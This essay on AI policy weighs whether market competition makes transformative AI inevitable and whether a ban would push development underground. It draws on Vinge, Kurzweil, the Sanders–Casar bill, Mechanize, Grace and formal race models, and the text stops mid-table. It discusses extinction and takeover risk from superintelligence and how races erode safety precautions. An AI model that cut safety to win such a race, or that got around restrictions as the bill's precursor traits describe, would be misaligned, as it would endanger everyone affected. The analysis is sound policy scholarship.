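# Whether Market Competition Makes Transformative AI Inevitable, and Whether a Ban Would Only Drive It Underground

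## The two claims and where they came from

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive tasks. A widely used superintelligence would almost certainly be transformative, but AI that did most office work only as well as people do could be too.

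People who oppose restrictions on transformative AI often make two claims together. One is that competition for profit and power will bring it about whatever anyone decides. The other is that a ban would only move the work to places where nobody can oversee it. The inevitability claim is a prediction that nobody will stop developing it for good. The underground claim is a prediction about what would happen if a government did ban the work. Either claim could be true without the other. Competition might make every government unwilling to pass a ban that would have worked, and a ban might be widely evaded while the technology stays out of reach for a century.

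### How developers build frontier AI

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the developers who build them. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, code and images through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Specialised chips do the arithmetic, with tens of thousands or more working together in data centres. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations takes 10,000 H100s about a month and 100 H100s about eight years. Researchers also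 keep finding better methods, and this algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given level of ability. A compute threshold is a legal limit on training compute or chip numbers above which a rule applies. Because of algorithmic progress, it permits more capable systems each year unless lawmakers lower it. Large data centres are also harder to hide than methods, because they need a building and a great deal of electricity, while a researcher can simply remember a method.

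### From Vinge to Kurzweil

The inevitability claim predates today's AI systems. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event the Singularity. His account of how it would happen came from the statistician I. J. Good, who had reasoned in the 1960s that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion".

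Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought that if the singularity was possible, it would happen, even if every government in the world understood the threat and feared it. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first." He allowed that the singularity might be impossible, either because the critics of machine intelligence were right or because the brain's computing power was so far beyond 1990s hardware that progress would level off first.

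The argument holds even if nobody wants superintelligence, because each step benefits whoever takes it, and anyone who declines a step falls behind a rival who takes it. Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety, arguing that rules strict enough to control a superhuman mind would also make it less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous version. But even this early statement of the argument leaves room for choice about how the technology arrives. Vinge called humans "the initiators", free to set the initial conditions and to make things happen in less harmful ways.

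Vinge's argument also assumes that each rival would rather have the technology than see nobody have it. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, rejects that assumption in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This objection does not defeat Vinge's argument if governments do not believe the danger is that great.

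The best-known call to stop came from Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He wrote about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. According to the staff briefing for a House Committee on Science hearing, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), Joy feared that these fields would converge in tiny intelligent machines able to copy themselves. The staff noted that many experts dismissed this as science fiction, but that it started a debate. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant abandoning certain fields of research altogether.

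Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of computing, replied in the trade magazine *Interactive Week* on October 23, 2000. He shared Joy's worry about self-replicating technologies, did not think it exaggerated, and claimed some credit for having alerted Joy to it. But he disagreed with Joy's remedy, and Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, made both claims in arguing against it.

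He defended the first claim on economic grounds. "In a competitive environment, it is an economic imperative to go down these roads," he wrote, and turning back would be economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations. He added that nobody could stop nanotechnology by closing one project, because it grew out of a general trend towards miniaturisation that many separate projects were pursuing for different reasons. A few paragraphs later he made the second claim, that abandoning broad areas of technology "will only push these technologies underground", beyond the reach of ethics and regulation. Less responsible people, such as terrorists, would then have a monopoly on deadly expertise, he argued.

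That sentence contains two predictions, that the work would continue and that more reckless people would be doing it. One could be right and the other largely wrong. A ban might end nearly all of an activity but leave a dangerous remnant, or it might leave much of the activity running under people no more reckless than before.

Kurzweil named no broad ban that had turned out as he predicted. His test case was the computer virus, where defenders had kept the damage to a tiny fraction of the benefits of computing. In 2004 he returned to it, arguing that restricting knowledge about viruses would have slowed the defenders down. This is a fair argument for openness but weak evidence about bans, because anyone with a computer can write a virus, while a frontier training run needs a data centre. Kurzweil also expected societies to respond far more intensely to self-replicating things that could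 kill on a large scale, and that response might well include enforcement that nobody bothered to try against computer viruses.

He did support some prohibitions, under what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers should give up building physical entities that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-replicating machines that carry their own replication codes. Machines would instead have to get the codes from a secure central server, which could withhold them. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance.

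If competition defeated all restraint, these narrow bans would fail along with the broad ones. Kurzweil's position makes sense only if the outcome depends on how much a rule makes people give up. A ban on one hazardous design leaves most of the profit in the field, so few people have reason to evade it, whereas a ban on the whole field leaves them no legal way to work in it. Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, repeated the underground claim almost word for word, but said that stopping these technologies was not feasible, "at least not without adopting a totalitarian system". That changed his claim from a ban being impossible to enforce to enforcement being unacceptable, which may be right but needs different evidence.

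### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

For two decades this was a dispute among futurists. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, called for a six-month halt on AI training. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). In October 2025 the institute asked for a prohibition on superintelligence. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed the statement, as did Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). Within days Mindplex's opinion piece *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) dismissed it as a futile attempt to halt technological progress. The start-up Mechanize has argued the same case at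 much greater length.

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI below that level.

Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* that the sponsors define superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier outline by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar. It included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI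 that matches people across a broad range of tasks is a good description of transformative AI, so under the earlier wording the permanent ban would have covered transformative AI as well as superintelligence.

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Most outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above that line. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

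People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their outline also includes a "corporate death penalty". It commits the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence. Researchers outside government have already drafted a treaty for this purpose.

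Supporters and critics disagree about whether the bill would be a broad relinquishment or a fine-grained one. Casar has said that it would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. His critics point to a further clause, which forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the ban would reach systems already in use, because the sponsors say in their press release that today's models have both abilities. On that reading, which the clause seems to support, developers would have to give up much of what they now sell, and by Kurzweil's logic the bill would provoke much more evasion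 than a rule against one hazardous design.

The bill will probably not pass in this form. It faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (Fortune, 2026). President Trump made the race argument to the UN General Assembly that same week, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it.

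Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the opposing case in an essay for *The Dispatch* in December 2025. He argued that calls for a ban rest on speculation, while AI is already producing results in medicine, materials science and climate research. In ITIF's summary, he argues that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind, and he proposes managing the risks through incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Castro added in an ITIF statement (2026) that China would not stop just because the United States did, so Americans would lose their lead and still face the risks.

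Castro's objection differs from the underground claim, though the two are easy to confuse. He expects an American ban to halt progress in America, which means he expects Americans to obey it. The Chinese work he has in mind is already under way and would continue with or without an American law. This is a serious objection to a ban by one country, but it does not show that a ban would drive AI work into hiding. An agreement that included China would answer the objection, if the parties could verify compliance.

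### What would count against each claim

The inevitability claim has a strong and a weak version, and people switch between them. The strong version is that transformative AI will be built in roughly the same form and at roughly the same time whatever people choose. The weak version is that it will be built eventually, though choices can change when and how. Vinge's remark about initial conditions fits the weak version better.

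Historical examples can count against the strong claim if they show people deliberately delaying a feasible, lucrative technology for decades or pushing it into a different form. In AI, a law or a company's decision that moved the date or changed the design of frontier systems would count, provided that competitors did not fill the gap within months. The weak claim is much harder to refute, since its defenders can answer any delay with "not yet". Only a technical barrier, or a renunciation that lasted for generations while the knowledge and the profit were available, would count against it. This also makes the weak claim less useful to anyone deciding on a policy, since a person can accept it in full and still favour a ban that delays transformative AI by forty years.

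"Underground" needs the same care. In this debate it means out of regulators' sight or reach, and people use it for four quite different things:

- a secret state programme, with a government's money and protection behind it;
- a hidden private project, run by a company or group that conceals its work from its own government;
- an illegal market, in which many buyers and sellers trade forbidden goods such as smuggled chips or stolen models;
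- a move to a country without the rule, where the work may go on quite openly.

Kurzweil's terrorists would be running a hidden private project, and the remedy for a concealed data centre is inspection. A company that moves its laboratory to another country can operate openly there, so the remedy is diplomacy. Evidence about one way of evading a ban is poor evidence about another. For example, smugglers may find it easy to move a few thousand chips even if no one can gather and power enough of them for a frontier training run.

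The word "only" in "would only push it underground" makes a claim about quantity. Let B be the amount of the activity within a ban's reach before the ban, U the amount that continues in hiding afterwards, and A the amount that moves abroad. The displaced share is then

D = (U + A) / B

Suppose that developers in the banning countries devote a million H100-equivalents to frontier training. After the ban, 50,000 keep running in secret and another 150,000 move to countries without one. The displaced share, D, is then 0.2, and the ban has ended four fifths of the activity. Work that a rival country was already doing counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator, but any extra work it takes on because of the ban counts towards A. The claim that a ban would only drive the work underground requires D to be close to 1. A share of 0.2 would support only the weaker claim that a ban pushes some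 of the work underground, which is true of nearly every prohibition.

A low share would not prove that a ban on superintelligence had succeeded, however. The harm from alcohol or ivory grows roughly with the quantity, so ending four fifths of the trade ends much of the harm, but a single project that built superintelligence might be enough to cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent. The share therefore has to be considered together with the size of the largest surviving project, because 50,000 H100-equivalents in one bunker pose a greater risk than the same number scattered among a thousand hobbyists. The share can also differ depending on whether one counts spending, chips or researchers, and by any of these measures it can rise over the years as evaders learn.

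A ban on something profitable would count against the underground claim if most of the activity stopped and did not reappear elsewhere. This is hard to establish because people who break a ban do not report it, and a low count may only mean that nobody looked hard. Investigators have to rely on indirect evidence such as prices, seizures, trade records, electricity use and the accounts of defectors. It is just as easy to underestimate a ban's effect, because arrests and seizures make the news but abandoned projects do not. A ban that ended nine tenths of an activity can therefore look, from the headlines, as if it ended none of it.

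## Arguments that competition makes transformative AI inevitable

Vinge and Kurzweil each put the argument from competition in a few sentences. Written out in full, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Transformative AI is physically possible.
2. It would quickly give whoever adopts it a large economic or military advantage.
3. Nothing else would give the same advantage at a similar cost.
4. Many companies and governments could build it.
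5. No authority can bind all of them.
6. Therefore at least one of them will build it.

Much depends on how many could build it. Suppose each of n developers independently has a probability q of building the technology in any given year. The chance that nobody has built it after t years is then

(1 − q)^(nt)

If 20 developers each have a 2% chance per year of going ahead, the chance that all of them hold back for ten years is 0.98^200, or less than 2%. With three developers, it is 0.98^30, or about 55%. The formula assumes that developers decide independently. A treaty, a frightening accident or a shortage of chips would hold many of them back at once, and the chance that all 20 hold back might then be closer to the figure for three.

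The weak inevitability claim follows if transformative AI is physically possible, many developers are capable of building it, no common authority governs them, research continues, and somebody always wants the result. The advantage it would give and the lack of substitutes explain why somebody would want it. The strong claim also needs two premises that its defenders seldom state. The first is that whenever one developer holds back, a rival takes its place within months, since otherwise the date of arrival would change. The second is that only one kind of design can win, since otherwise people could choose a different one.

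The conclusion depends on at least one capable developer thinking the prize is worth the danger to itself. The list also leaves out this assumption, which Miotti disputes.

### Simultaneous invention

The fullest recent defence of inevitability comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They expect the same technologies to appear in much the same order and form regardless of what anyone chooses, but they accept that bans and regulation can cause delay. Their position therefore falls between the strong claim and the weak one.

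They argue first that technologies turn up soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process smelters still use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed almost identical telephone designs at the patent office on the same day, February 14, 1876. They also estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

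The theory behind these stories comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that most scientific discoveries are "multiples", made by more than one person independently. He thought that "singletons", discoveries made by only one person, were the exceptions that needed explaining. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, one of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished that other scientists later rediscovered independently. Merton also claimed that all discoveries are multiples "in principle". This is hard to test, because a defender can always say that a second person would have made the discovery if the first hadn't published it.

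Estimates of how common multiples are vary widely. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, concludes that they are relatively common for ideas people already know will be big, and much less so for the rest. His tentative figures, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports them, fall far short of a dominant pattern, at 2–3% for simultaneous scientific discoveries and perhaps an 8% chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within the next decade.

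Other researchers find more simultaneous discoveries. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched over 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same older reference, so that later researchers cited the new work instead. They found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples, which supports Merton, but their measure can overcount because two papers can replace the same older work without containing the same idea. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that 34 of 80 annotated papers were independent simultaneous discoveries, while in another 30 cases the same authors had spread a finding over several publications. Transformative AI has about as many people pursuing it as any scientific goal ever has, so the higher figures are probably the better guide to it.

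Even when multiples are common, some possible discoveries can go unmade. Merton modelled discoveries with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent random events coincide. If each possible discovery attracts one discoverer on average in a given period, 37% attract nobody, 37% attract one person and 26% attract two or more. Historians looking only at the discoveries that were made would find that about two in five were multiples, and would miss the 37% of possible discoveries that nobody made. Li and colleagues found that some breakthroughs draw far more discoverers than Merton's model predicts.

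Simultaneous invention shows that a single inventor rarely matters much. Without Bell, the world would have had Gray's telephone at about the same time. But the telephone is little evidence about the effect of a ban, which would hold back everyone within its reach at once. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem, because of a social need or developments within the science. A ban would act on the second condition. If it kept most investigators away from the problem, Merton's theory would give no reason to expect the discovery when it would otherwise have come.

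People can neglect a valuable invention even when nobody forbids work on it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Over thousands of years, various people independently noticed that moulds and other fungi hold back bacteria. Alexander Fleming noticed it again in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. This eleven-year delay counts heavily against the idea that invention quickly follows once the prerequisites are in place.

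The GPT-4 example has a similar weakness, because it begins in 2020 and leaves out the choices that led there. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago points out that Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when publishing was not the most profitable option. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return. Drago thinks that such decisions brought general AI decades closer. He gives little evidence for "decades", and on the Mechanize view some other laboratory would soon have found the transformer anyway. But if those decisions moved the date by even five years, the strong claim is wrong about timing. However, all his examples are of people speeding AI up. A rich donor can do that alone, whereas slowing a field down takes the agreement of nearly everyone who could do the work.

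### Isolated societies and rival states

Barnett and colleagues also cite societies that developed without contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation and his had been developing apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated and terraced their fields, built cities on rectangular grids around public plazas, and used currency and the concept of zero. Both had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

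The inventions two societies shared mean little unless we also consider those that only one of them had, which in 1519 included iron tools, gunpowder and ocean-going ships. Drago adds the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues count among the convergent inventions. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys, and the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but they had no carts. Historians often attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas used llamas to carry packs but never to pull anything. He also mentions a Greek machine for astronomical calculation from the second century BC, which nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century AD, and Roman concrete, whose recipe builders lost for nearly two thousand years.

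None of these cases involves a society rejecting a technology it knew to be decisive. A cart saves less labour without an ox to pull it, so the advantage may have been small. Still, gaps of fifteen centuries are hard to reconcile with the claim that technologies arrive in roughly the same order everywhere.

The Aztecs' fate suggests a better argument for determinism, based on selection. People adopt or ignore technologies for many reasons, but a society whose choices leave it weak loses wars and markets to its neighbours, or copies them to survive. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) describes this mechanism. When one country adopted policies that stopped growth, development continued elsewhere until other countries could invade it or force it to reform. Competition removes losing choices slowly, so historians can be right both that people made choices at every stage of a single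 invention and that a clear direction appears over a thousand years.

However, selection is a poor guide to speed. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, responds to Mechanize's image of the stream by observing that a lot of the world's water is not in the ocean. Some of it sits in mountain lakes, and some has been ice for over a million years. The Amish still live among people with every modern advantage. Keller also argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it gradually and peacefully, while in India the end of British rule displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

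Another limit of this argument matters more for superintelligence. Selection favours technologies that make their adopters stronger, and it works through many trials, in which some societies fail and others learn from them. A superintelligence that killed its builders would give them no advantage over their rivals, and if it killed everyone else too, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

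### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In a longer chapter, published the same year under the same title, Bostrom proposed what he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that as long as scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight, and does not specify which machine will provide them.

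He thinks it plausible because general progress makes neglected things easy. If a project costs $10 billion today and the cost halves every two years, it will cost about $10 million in twenty years, and thousands of organisations could then afford what only a few can now. A government enforcing a ban would have more people to watch every year. But some of that fall in cost would come from research that the ban had stopped, so costs would probably fall more slowly under a ban than they do today.

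Bostrom writes that the conjecture is compatible with denying any strong version of inevitability. If history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might come at a different time and place, or there might be no revolution, only a slow trickle of inventions. Obtaining a capability also does not mean that anyone will use it. He adds that the conjecture could be false if a capability is so difficult that endless effort never achieves it, or if people never develop something they could have developed, even though research continues all around it.

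A permanent and successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the latter. Someone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail therefore assumes the point in dispute. The conjecture is a reasonable guess about the very long run, and it supports only the weak claim.

### Technologies with no substitute

One objection is that people have held technologies back, and Barnett and colleagues discuss two well-known cases. Regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but they reply that coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job about as cheaply. Nobody clones human beings, but they argue that a country that did would wait decades or even centuries for any benefit. They say the true test is a technology with "unique, irreplaceable capabilities", such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them.

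Barnett and colleagues give other examples. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press through licensing and censorship, but Protestantism grew anyway. Smugglers took British machine designs abroad in the early nineteenth century. In the 1990s, the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with a back door for the government, but the policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

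Drago objects that the thesis narrows over the course of the essay, from the claim that technologies emerge "almost spontaneously" once the conditions are right to the claim that only those conferring a decisive advantage do. He also calls the position unfalsifiable, because whenever people succeed in holding a technology back, the position's defenders can say that it must not have been decisive.

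Narrowing the claim seems fair, since stating its conditions improves it, but the charge of circularity is harder to answer. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by rating technologies on what people knew about their value before anyone restricted them, then counting how many of the highly rated ones people still held back. Their essay gives a few examples but no such count. Grace lists possible counterexamples, including a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide while American regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. Barnett and colleagues could reasonably reply that a vaccine does not let one country overpower another. But if only military technologies and a few others meet that condition, the sample is very small for inferring a law of history.

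The printing press and encryption software also share the weakness of Kurzweil's virus example, because copying them takes nothing like a data centre.

The supply of substitutes can also change. Drago gives the example of solar power, which governments subsidised until it could compete with fossil fuels. If governments can create substitutes deliberately, a technology that looks irreplaceable today might be replaceable in twenty years, which would weaken the case that it is inevitable.

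### From tools to agents

Even if competition guarantees some sort of powerful AI, that AI might help people do their jobs, and Barnett and colleagues need a further argument to show that it will replace them. They give the example of cleaning a room. A company could equip a human cleaner with a vacuum or a robotic arm, or it could build a humanoid robot that does the whole job. The human cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once.

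If a person still has to do a fraction h of the work on each room, even perfect tools can multiply that person's output by at most 1/h, or ten times when h is one tenth. Full automation removes this limit. The essay applies this reasoning to virtually every job and concludes that companies that automate fully will eventually beat those that do not.

The limit matters less where people value human involvement for its own sake, as a patient might want a human doctor, or where the law requires a person to take responsibility. Drago also thinks tools could compete on price and quality for a long time. He argues that more individuals want to stay employable than there are businesses buying automation, so toolmakers would get faster feedback and their costs would fall as they sold more. He would like to see AI that is trained on one person's knowledge and serves only that person, and superhuman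 systems in narrow fields, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But he fears the opportunity is temporary, because people who have lost their jobs to automation cannot afford tools.

Drago admits he cannot guarantee any of this, and part of his case is now outdated. He wrote when AI agents were still clumsy, and took that as a sign that tools had a head start. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also has a company that builds the personal AI he recommends, just as Mechanize is in the business of automation and ends its essay by advertising for engineers.

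Both sides expect transformative AI. Drago wants AI that is "just as transformative" as full automation, with fewer of the harms, so he disagrees with Mechanize about what form it will take. If he is right, the strong claim is wrong about that form, but his argument does not support the view that transformative AI will never arrive.

### Developers who count their own risk

Grace disputes the unstated premise that someone will think the prize worth the danger. She points out that nobody builds machines that are bad for their owners. For example, nobody is racing to develop a machine that spreads caviar on roads. People also eat hardly any sand, even without a treaty against it, because almost everyone can see that eating it is a bad idea. If superintelligence would very probably kill the people who made it, building it would be a bad idea too, and a rival's interest in it would be no reason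 to build it.

She works this out with three simple games between two players. Building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In what she calls the suicide race, any building at all destroys everything, and each player loses ten units. In the last game there is a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. These are the payoffs to one player:

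| Game | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of destruction | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

Each player does best to build in the arms race and to hold back in the suicide race, whatever the other does. With a 50% risk, the best choice is to do the same as the other player. Two players who trust each other to hold back then have no reason to build, but two who expect each other to build will both do so.

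With the same payoffs, the incentive to build depends on the risk. Let p be the chance of destruction and L the loss it brings. The expected payoff from building alone is then 9 − (10 + L)p, which is better than holding back only if p is less than 9/(10 + L). With Grace's loss of ten units, the risk has to be below 45%. If extinction is ten times as bad as that, the risk has to be below about 8%. In the survey of AI researchers that Grace cites, the median respondent put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. At that level of risk, whether there is a race at all depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat.

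A player who is sure that the rival will build anyway, however, does better by building whenever p is below 90%, no matter how large L is, because the danger exists either way and building at least prevents defeat. This is the best reply to Grace within her own game, and people in AI companies and governments often say something close to it. It assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, the threshold falls below 90%.

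Grace also tried a more detailed model, in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, AI that has not been made safe has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and half the benefit of your safety work carries over to the rival. Your best response is still to put all your effort into safety and let the rival win, because a safer rival is worth more to you than a chance of coming first. Grace says that her models are probably not very good, and racing is the better choice under other plausible numbers. She concludes only that nobody should take an arms race for granted.

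She later made the same point in a post for AI Impacts, using the example of several cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can get such a prize. The cities are racing, but it doesn't follow that any of them has an incentive to.

The inevitability argument therefore depends on people's beliefs about the risk, and those beliefs differ. If many developers could build the technology, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. Better evidence about the risk would help only if it reached and convinced the optimists. So Grace's argument is strongest while there are few capable developers, and it weakens as costs fall.

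### An authority over all of them

No authority can bind every developer today, but people can change that. Bostrom notes in the shorter of his two chapters that human societies have joined into larger and larger units, from tribes and villages to nations, and lately to bodies like the European Union and some partial forms of global governance. He thinks the trend might end in what he calls a singleton, a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. A singleton could stop arms races, and it could do without a technology and not risk losing out to an outside competitor. Bostrom adds that it might increase other risks. People would also have reason to fear a singleton because they would have nowhere to go if it turned out badly.

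Better means of coordination could also come sooner than a world state. New ways of checking what other countries are doing would make their promises easier to trust, and AI may help provide these. If so, the contest is partly between the people improving coordination and the people building the AI systems it would have to control. Villages took thousands of years to become nations, while AI developers are months ahead of one another, so coordination might not improve in time.

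Coordination does not always need a central authority either. Grace points out that countries with very different cultures have often arrived at similar limits on risky research without a binding agreement. China, for example, imprisoned the scientist who edited the genes of babies there, although no treaty required it to. The same could happen with AI if several governments separately came to fear losing power to machines they could not control. As long as a frontier system needs a vast number of chips, an agreement has to bind only the few governments and companies that can get them, rather than everyone who knows how to train a model.

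## What formal models of races and bans predict

The players in Grace's model choose between building and holding back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an older model in which every team builds and chooses only how careful to be.

### How a race erodes safety

The model has n teams. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and his coauthors call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as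 a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, since a developer can know its budget and still not know how hard the problem is. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

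s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leads to disaster half the time and gives each an expected payoff of 0.25. Each would get 0.5 if both chose complete safety, but either could then raise its own payoff to about 0.54 by cutting its safety to 0.8, so the safe arrangement would not last.

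If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It has no reason to do so if that is worth no more than letting the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e. With e = 1, a leader with a capability of 0.9 and a rival at 0.6 therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is no more than e. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is below en − e + 1. With μ = 1, the formulas (and a longer one for public capabilities when μ exceeds e) give these chances of disaster:

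| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity generally raise the risk of disaster, and the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. But adding teams can slightly lower the risk when skill counts for much more than risk-taking. With μ = 4, enmity of 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

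Despite its name, e measures how bad defeat is compared with disaster. A team that thought extinction a hundred times worse than defeat would have an e close to zero and take nearly full precautions. This agrees with Grace's conclusion that the incentive to race depends on how people rate the danger.

The model shows that competition can lead teams to build AI more dangerously than any of them would like. It cannot show that competition makes transformative AI inevitable, because it assumes that the AI will be built. In the model, some team always wins, and even a team that chooses complete safety still builds.

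### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

To ask whether racing is forced, the players need the option of holding back. People who think they have no real choice usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. These are the payoffs to you:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
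|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 1 |

The alternative is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone:

| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
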